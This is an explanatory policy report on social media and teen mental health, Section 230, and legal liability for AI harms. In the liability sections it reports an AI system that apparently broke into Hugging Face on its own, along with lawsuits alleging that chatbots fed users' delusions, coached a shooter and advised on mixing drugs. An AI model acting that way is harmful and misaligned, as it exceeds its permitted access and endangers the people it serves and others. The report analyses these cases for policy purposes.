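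Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread from college to college, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. It found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse, and that more students said poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* put the increases at 7 percent for depression and 20 percent for anxiety, but wrongly described them as differences between students with and without accounts.

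This is some of the best evidence that social media can cause harm, but it concerns a product very different from today's. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the harm to those students did not come from an algorithm choosing what they saw. A rule about ranking, even if adopted in 2005, would not have prevented it.

### Experiments in quitting

In a randomized trial, chance decides who quits, so mental health cannot affect who ends up in which group. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trial, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for one week.

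Six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person with a middle score past about 2 percent of the others. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Across both platforms, the improvement was equivalent to about 4 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" rather than "sometimes."

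Everyone in the trial was an adult, and fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed it. Those who left Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps, so the trial mostly measured the effect of replacing Instagram with similar apps. When the researchers applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to be wary of the large surveys, whichever side cites them.

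Smaller trials tend to show bigger benefits. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of 32 articles in *The effects of social media restriction*. Haidt and Rausch give their figures as improvements of 0.19 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. But the trials had 5,544 participants in total, fewer than a fifth as many as the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Chris Ferguson, another psychologist, pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers reanalyzed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones made them feel better. Haidt and Rausch compare the early discomfort to withdrawal.

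The trials as a group provide the weakest evidence on teenagers, the people lawmakers most want to protect. Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* covers a University of California review that objects to the focus on adults in research on restricting social media. According to one of its authors, 40 percent of the experiments found harmful effects or no effects. Some of the review's authors have declared ties to companies in the industry. The objection about adults is sound despite those ties, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the same trials to show that teenagers are safe.

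### What a small average can hide

A small average effect can come from large effects on a few people. In the Instagram experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure and more than twice the gain of any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming, but it fits the Melbourne finding on young girls. Orben's later work also points to differences by age, so the skeptics are not claiming that the effect is equally small for everyone.

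More fundamentally, Felton points out that the trials don't test what Twenge and Haidt claim. They measure the effect of quitting on heavy users, while the claim is about the effect of joining. Someone who learned at 12 to compare herself constantly with other girls may not lose the habit when she deletes an app at 20. Most trials also last only a few weeks, but children use social media for years.

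Felton thinks the most important difference is scale. In a trial, one person leaves and her friends stay. She may miss their plans and still hear what people post about her, and the culture around her doesn't change. Haidt and Rausch cite research in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most of the campus also quit, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, have paid for this to happen.

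Felton says this does not prove Haidt right, only that small effects in trials are compatible with a large effect of mass adoption. National trends are ambiguous too. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) notes that well-being has fallen markedly among under-25s in English-speaking countries, while in Asia and Europe it has stayed flat or improved. Haidt and Rausch respond by citing an international survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018.

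Social media did serious harm, and the clearest cases are abuse and exploitation. It probably also made some teenagers more depressed, especially younger girls who used it heavily. The evidence doesn't show that it caused most of the national decline in teenagers' mental health.

Haidt and Rausch think lawmakers should act without waiting for more evidence. They ask readers to apply the civil trial standard, whether harm is more likely than not, because a mistaken restriction would only make children wait until 16 for an account, whereas mistaken inaction could harm millions. That is a reasonable argument for a law in 2026, when lawmakers have two decades of experience to draw on, but it doesn't show that a legislature could have written a good law in 2006.

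### ITIF's objection

In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the assumption that early regulation would have produced a better internet. People disagree about what a better internet would be. Some want platforms to remove more controversial material, and others want less removed. A ban on targeted advertising would protect privacy but might mean that users have to pay. Keeping children off social media would protect them from some harms but cut them off from friends and useful communities. ITIF doubts that policymakers who can't agree on these choices now could have agreed 20 years ago, when they knew less.

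Agreement on a goal may not be enough to pass a law. Congress broadly wants a privacy law but has been stuck for years on whether individuals should be able to sue, whether federal law should override state law, and whether companies should need consent in advance. A law that does pass can also backfire. ITIF expects that greater liability would lead platforms to censor more and that age checks would reduce users' privacy.

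The objection works well against rules on speech, where Republicans and Democrats want opposite things, but less well elsewhere. Nobody in Congress defends sexual extortion, and 91 senators voted for the same children's safety bill. ITIF itself writes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law "years ago," which concedes that an earlier rule would have been better on at least one subject. The remaining disagreement is over which early rules can help.

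### What past rules did

The internet rules that legislatures have passed have had mixed results. The most commonly cited warning is the 2018 exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. ITIF argues that this kind of regulation can endanger sex workers. The usual explanation is that websites shut down the pages where sex workers had advertised and screened clients. ITIF gives no figures, so we can't tell from this example how large the risk is.

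COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, is a better test of acting early, because it came six years before Facebook. Platforms generally responded to its parental-consent rule for children under 13 by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking new users for a date of birth, which a child can make up. Felton cites American and British research suggesting that most adolescents join social media before they turn 13, despite the minimum age.

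Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is the kind of privacy law that many in Congress regret not having. It gives people rights over their personal data and was not designed to protect mental health. Haidt and Rausch cite an estimate that growing internet use lowered well-being in more than 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024, most strongly among the young. The estimate can't show what effect the regulation had, because the period begins before it took effect and nobody can observe Europe without it. Still, it suggests that a privacy law alone would not have protected American teenagers.

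### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia has gone furthest, requiring large platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts since December 10, 2025. Companies can be fined, but children and parents face no penalty. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave just before or as the ban began with their answers about three months later.

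| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agrees that kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent is unaware that the child used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

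The number of accounts fell by about a fifth, but use barely fell, since children can watch much of the material without logging in or can borrow someone else's account. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. The main reason they gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The regulator concluded that the conditions for the policy to work did not exist yet and that it was too early to judge the outcome. Parents' awareness also fell, which may be a side effect of the policy and is worrying if it means that children are hiding what they do.

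Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared social media use just below and just above 16, the age at which the ban stops applying. Adolescents on either side of that birthday are otherwise much alike, so an effective ban should produce a sudden jump in use at 16. The researchers found no clear evidence of one among 408 adolescents, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

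The study was too small to show that the ban had failed, though some news coverage might lead a reader to think it had. The researchers chose a sample size that could reliably detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, which would be an enormous effect, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, which is roughly what a modest effect would look like.

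Enforcement has tightened since. Meta says it has removed 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in the ban's first year, half of them since July, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*. Parliament has doubled the maximum fine, and the regulator is investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Opponents have challenged the ban in Australia's High Court, arguing that it violates the right to political communication, as CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports.

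In principle, a national ban is the experiment Felton wants, because it applies to a whole generation at once rather than to one volunteer. Australia's ban has not yet been that experiment, because most children stayed on social media. It also doesn't show what a ban in 2006 would have done, because Australia was trying to remove children from services that most of their friends already used. A limit set before those habits formed might have met less resistance, although COPPA's history is a reason to doubt it. For supporters, the most encouraging result may be that fewer children now think everyone else is on social media.

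### The Collingridge dilemma and Colorado's AI Act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested in it and people have organized their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. Congress wrote Section 230 early, without this knowledge. By the time Australia wrote its ban, more was known about the effects, but enforcement was harder.

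ITIF is right that nobody can predict what AI will be like in 20 years. The other half of the dilemma is that while lawmakers wait for better information, the companies and habits that a later law would have to change keep growing.

Colorado tried to act early on AI. In 2024 it passed a law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. The law created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which AI systems unlawfully treat some groups worse than others, and required assessments of a system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations," according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC.

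Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, and then a federal lawsuit challenged it and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps narrower requirements on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence an important decision. These begin on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

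Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who sponsored the bill, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time." ITIF could fairly quote that as support. But the law was never applied, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

Goodwin mentions several reasons for Colorado's retreat: worries about overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act. These are mostly signs of political pressure rather than evidence that Colorado found its remedy to be mistaken, so they are also not quite the reasons ITIF would predict. Collingridge expected organized opposition to come late in a technology's life, but in Colorado it took about two years. People who want early rules for AI may therefore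 have little time to establish them.

Other states have kept passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1 but described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators mostly chose narrower subjects instead.

### Rules that need no forecast

A legislature can act early with less foresight by requiring companies to disclose what they know and to let outside researchers study their products. It doesn't first have to decide which harms will turn out to matter. In a similar spirit, Collingridge thought governments should favor decisions that they could easily correct once they learned more.

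Social media's history supports requiring companies to disclose their internal research better than it supports most other early rules. In 2020 Meta ran an experiment, Project Mercury, in which randomly chosen users left Facebook for a week. By the company's summary, those users reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work and dismissed the result as "tainted" by media coverage of the company, according to Haidt and Rausch. The public learned of the experiment in November 2025, because school districts had sued and obtained the documents. One week-long experiment would not have settled the scientific dispute, but other researchers could have tested and improved on it five years sooner.

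Independent researchers have otherwise depended on the company's cooperation. For the 2020 election experiment, Meta placed the invitations in people's feeds, deactivated the accounts and measured who logged back in. The outside academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but it could have declined to take part. But some useful evidence was available from the start. Braghieri and colleagues' paper, published in 2022, used data on students' mental health from the years around Facebook's expansion.

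Legislators writing a disclosure rule still have to guess what will matter. In 2005, they would have had to decide which records companies should keep, and they might have asked about privacy settings but not sleep. A company that must publish its internal research may do less of it, so giving outsiders the right to collect their own data is probably safer than requiring companies to hand over their research. Disclosure also leaves legislators to decide whether to act. Haugen's documents reached Congress in 2021, and the Kids Online Safety Act is still not law.

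## Does Section 230 protect AI companies, and who would pay for AI harm?

Lawmakers who regret Section 230 want to deny AI companies the same protection. The companies probably never had it for most of what a chatbot writes, because Section 230 covers information that someone else supplied, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Even when a company has no immunity, an injured person must still prove that it did something wrong and that this caused the harm. In two early AI cases, the plaintiffs lost for reasons unrelated to Section 230.

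### Who created the words?

Many lawsuits against technology companies end up in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Under the test applied in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Section 230 protects a company when three things are true:

1. The company provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app.
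2. The lawsuit treats the company as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

AI cases mostly depend on the third point. The National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* quotes the definition of an information content provider, which is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Because of the words "in part," a company that helps write something can be liable along with the user who asked for it. But not all help counts. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit asked whether Meta had "materially" contributed to other people's ads and found that it had not.

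In the simplest case, a customer falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant poisoned its customers. The restaurant can sue the customer but not the site, because the customer is the information content provider.

In the Ninth Circuit this holds even if the site's algorithm promotes the post. The plaintiffs in *Doe 1* were Rohingya, members of a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar, who argued that Facebook's design had rewarded and amplified incitement against them. The court ruled in April 2026 that matching users with content is part of publishing, even when the users did not ask for that content. But all three judges wrote or joined separate opinions objecting that their court's precedents had extended the law too far. Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, when it held that Section 230 did not cover the TikTok algorithm that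 showed a child a video of a "Blackout Challenge," according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

Now suppose the review site's AI reads 200 reviews and writes, "Customers report food poisoning." The same guide treats whether Section 230 protects such summaries as an open question that courts will soon have to answer. The site can argue from the law's text that it does, because Section 230's definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a kind of digest. But that phrase describes the tools a protected service may offer and does not make everything those tools produce someone else's words.

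A sensible answer would depend on where the accusation came from. The AI added very little if dozens of reviewers said they had been poisoned, but if none did, it invented the only defamatory part of the text. Cases in between are harder, such as a summary that turns one customer's upset stomach into several cases of food poisoning.

The closest rulings so far are about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in an investment scam said Meta's AI tool had written some of the fraudulent ads. The scammers supplied the basic idea, and the tool allegedly added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the defense succeeded that same month in *Suddeth v. Meta*,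 a case about similar ads, because those plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithm spread the ads, not who wrote them.

The National Law Review article suggests that Meta's tool should have kept its immunity because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. Courts have relied on that kind of neutrality to protect ranking systems. Neutrality seems less relevant here, because immunity under the statute depends on who created the information, and a tool can write a false sentence even if it treats all advertisers alike.

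In the last version, somebody asks a chatbot about the restaurant and the chatbot makes up the poisoning, so there is no customer to blame. During the February 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content. He assumed that Section 230 would not protect such output. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force.

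Many lawyers share Gorsuch's view. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from Section 230 when Lindsey Graham questioned him in May 2023, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

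AI companies could answer that a model's output comes from its training data, which other people wrote. According to the Mondaq article, this argument is hard to defend when the model writes something new instead of reproducing existing text. The argument would be stronger for a chatbot that finds a web page and quotes it accurately.

Whether a company is held liable may depend little on Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the journalist knew the accusation was false and that its terms of use warned about such errors. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed what he read. The *Bouck* plaintiffs also lost. They defeated the Section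 230 defense, but the judge then dismissed their case because federal securities law overrode their claims.

### How design claims got past Section 230

People injured by social media had a harder problem, since most of what they saw came from other users. Their lawyers turned to design-defect claims, which allege that a product's design, rather than other people's content, caused the injury. In the first big test, in Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since early childhood sued over her depression and anxiety.

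On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent. The jury did not have to decide whether an app is legally a product, because the California court handling these cases had dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 and let the negligence claim continue, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) was therefore a little imprecise in calling this the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. The distinction between negligence and product liability matters for AI because OpenAI now denies that ChatGPT is a product.

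Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that the woman had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused on June 9, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of the content.

Meta's argument deserved more weight than it got. Nobody scrolls through an empty feed for hours, so some of the harm must come from the design and the posts together. Other features are easier to separate from the posts, such as notifications that wake a child at night. The appeal will probably depend on whether the harm from the design can be separated from the harm from the posts. The plaintiff could lose on that question, because the judges in *Doe 1* treated the design of Facebook's feed as publishing, but California's appeal courts do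 not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) describes this approach as a second new theory of liability, alongside the personal injury theory. The approach is consistent with Section 230 because a company's own statements about safety are not somebody else's content.

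In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the same case that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal claim traditionally used over problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. According to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, he also limited teenagers' monthly use and told Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized interactions with children. But he would not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplaying videos, the features critics most often call addictive. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as his reasons.

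Four days later, on August 10, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a narrower question that may matter more in practice. One trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had 3,137 federal suits against social media companies pending before her that month, according to Hamit (2026). She had dismissed claims about features through which the companies act as publishers, but had let other claims proceed. Meta wanted to appeal immediately.

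Companies usually have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. Courts make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as a right not to be sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability," not immunity from suit, so Meta could raise it after the trial.

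The ruling did not change the scope of Section 230, but a company whose Section 230 defense fails early may now spend years on evidence and a trial before an appeals court considers that defense. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that Meta can afford this but smaller services cannot, and that they will take down users' speech to avoid being sued. Her EFF article also points out that the three judges did not discuss a 2008 ruling by the full Ninth Circuit, which said that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles." This omission is serious and gives Meta an argument if it seeks further review.

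Jury selection in the state attorneys general's case against Meta was due to begin two days after the ruling. The trial ended without a verdict. On August 26 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) values the deal with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories at up to $17.1 billion and reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

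The settlement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would also have to offer them a non-personalized feed, hide like counts by default and accept an independent auditor. Most obligations would last ten years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, individuals and schools kept their right to sue, and the federal part of the deal still needed Rogers's approval when the parties announced it. The feed option is close to the kind of change that Biedscheid thought he could not order, but a company can agree in a settlement to things that Section 230 might prevent a court from imposing.

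New Mexico won again in October, in a separate case over what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. That comes to about $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion.

Even so, the Los Angeles verdict came 22 years after Facebook opened, which supports the regret about delay.

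### Lawsuits over chatbots

People suing over chatbots use the same design theory, although they need it less to get around Section 230, which has not been central to the injury suits against AI companies so far. The theory helps them because courts already know how to judge a dangerous design or a missing warning, and can do so without treating the whole case as an attack on speech.

The first such suit to allege bodily injury was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024. Garcia, a Florida mother, blamed her son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and also sued Google. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge rejected this argument because Garcia objected to the app's design, such as its lack of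 age checks and reporting tools, not to the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

*ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI faced at least ten suits from families who said that people had harmed themselves or others after using ChatGPT. In June, Florida's attorney general filed a state case, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), which also names Altman as a defendant.

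Early rulings in these cases can sound more important than they are. In April a federal judge let a family's suit against OpenAI continue. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge decided only that the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

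California law bars AI companies from avoiding liability by arguing that a chatbot acted autonomously. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after mixing drugs and alcohol, rely on this law in their complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT advised him on which drugs to combine (CNA, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*, 2026). They must still prove that the product caused his death.

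### The bills in Congress

The regret over Section 230 led most directly to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June 2023. It would have removed the immunity for any claim based on a service's use or provision of generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

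If Gorsuch was right, the bill would have changed little for an ordinary chatbot. It would have mattered more for the review site's summary and Meta's advertising tool. It might also have removed protection from platforms that use generative AI to moderate posts. In 2024, a federal court held that X did not lose its protection by using AI this way.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, goes further by creating a federal right to sue. It would define AI systems as products, settling in plaintiffs' favor the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a system does. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and stricter state laws would remain in force.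 Like the Kids Online Safety Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Hawley's newest plan covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he imagined an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank, and said the people who made it should be responsible. MeriTalk reports that companies would be liable for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Hawley had not yet introduced the bill when he described it.

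Hawley's examples include large cyberattacks, a frontier capability risk far removed from the bullied child in Graham's 2023 argument for lawsuits. He applied the same belief that companies should pay for the harm they cause, while saying he did not know whether AI might destroy humanity.

Recklessness, though, usually means consciously ignoring a serious danger, which is a higher standard than the carelessness the Los Angeles jury had to find. The criminal provision could be broader, because the leading companies test their models for hacking ability and publish the results. They could hardly deny knowing about that ability, so a prosecution would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

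### Can lawsuits deal with frontier capability risks?

Autonomous hacking may be the frontier risk that suits liability best. In the OpenAI incident that Hawley is investigating, the AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim and the developer are both known, and no criminal used the system to carry out the attack. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.* (2026) describes an August ruling that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, gains "access" to a computer. The main legal difficulty is deciding which person. Hawley's plan would deal with this by making both the maker and the user answerable.

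Causation is much harder to prove when a person acts on a model's advice. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. The company replied that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Causation is disputed in that case even though the lawyers have his complete chat history. After a biological attack, investigators might find that the attacker had used several models, some textbooks and a friend's laboratory. Victims would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without a particular company's model. If the attacker had downloaded a model and run it privately, there might be no record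 of the conversations.

The next obstacle is that courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, are testing how this applies to chatbots. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions, explained how to operate weapons and advised him when the campus would be busiest. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* notes that the family also preemptively argues that Section 230 does not cover answers ChatGPT generates itself.

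OpenAI has largely argued that it is not responsible for the crime. In September it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026). One widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

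These motions matter well beyond Florida. If a company is not liable for facts that help a gunman, it might argue that it is also not liable for facts that help somebody grow a virus. OpenAI has also emphasized that the information ChatGPT gave was widely available in public sources. That argument is reasonable for the busiest time on a campus, but it would be weak if a model supplied the missing weapon-making steps Dario Amodei warned about, which an attacker could not easily find elsewhere.

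Foreseeability may be easier to prove in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities, and Altman later apologized. Basing liability on such knowledge gives companies a reason to monitor less, because a company that monitors its users closely will learn of more threats and can be blamed for each one it mishandles. A court could decide that failing to monitor is also negligent, but a statute could establish this before anyone is hurt.

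The last problem is the size of the potential claims, which are enormous even for the rich social media companies that states and school districts have sued. Bloomberg Intelligence put the theoretical liability from school district suits alone at almost $400 billion, according to Claims Journal (2026). A catastrophe could cost far more. The Los Angeles jury gave one plaintiff $3 million in compensation, before punitive damages. At that rate, an attack that injured a million people would produce $3 trillion in claims.

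No AI developer could pay that, and this limit affects its decisions before any harm occurs. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $3 trillion disaster, and the company is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $30 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. Spending $10 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would greatly benefit the public but lose money for shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

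Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that nearly happened. Companies would then pay for the risk gradually, while they could still afford it. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems but did little damage might be a good case. The proposal works only if near misses come before the disaster and courts can estimate harm that did not happen.

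Compulsory insurance is another option, since an insurer would charge more for dangerous models. But casualty insurers are used to technologies that spread slowly while evidence about their safety builds up. The Moody's article puts everyday AI in that group and contrasts it with a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity.

Smaller lawsuits could still help indirectly, because some of the controls that stop an agent from breaking into a bank would also make a larger attack less likely. The suits over suicide and delusions help less, because the changes they encourage, such as age checks and better responses to distress, do little to prevent biological attacks.

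Graham's comparison with nuclear power is useful here. A law dating from 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and to pay into a shared fund after a serious accident, and it limits their liability. Operators also need a license, because lawmakers did not want to rely on lawsuits after a meltdown.

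## Why is Section 230 cited against federal limits on state AI laws?

This year's verdicts against Meta relied on state negligence and consumer protection law. A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI might prevent people harmed by chatbots from suing under either kind of law, depending on how Congress wrote it. Opponents of such a law often say it would repeat the mistake of Section 230.

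Brad Carson has developed this argument furthest. He is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who runs an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules. In *A New Section 230* (2025), he called preemption "version 2.0 of Section 230" and predicted the same results for children, elections and injured people who want to sue. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), repeated the comparison in a letter to Senate leaders just before Section 230 turned 30.

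### Section 230 as a "meta-law"

Carson made the argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026. His written statement, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), calls Section 230 a "meta-law," a law that decides who will govern a new industry rather than how. When Congress passed Section 230, 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist.

Carson thinks the law then stopped developing. Courts no longer worked out, case by case, what platforms owed the people they harmed. The federal law overrode states' attempts to legislate, and Congress could not agree on a replacement. He warned that the first meta-law often becomes the last major law, because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections.

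He thinks preempting state AI laws without federal rules would do the same thing faster. In exchange for preemption, he wants a federal framework, which might include liability standards that agencies set by level of risk, independent audits, and compulsory insurance priced by what a system can do. Congress could adopt all of these without predicting what AI will look like in ten years.

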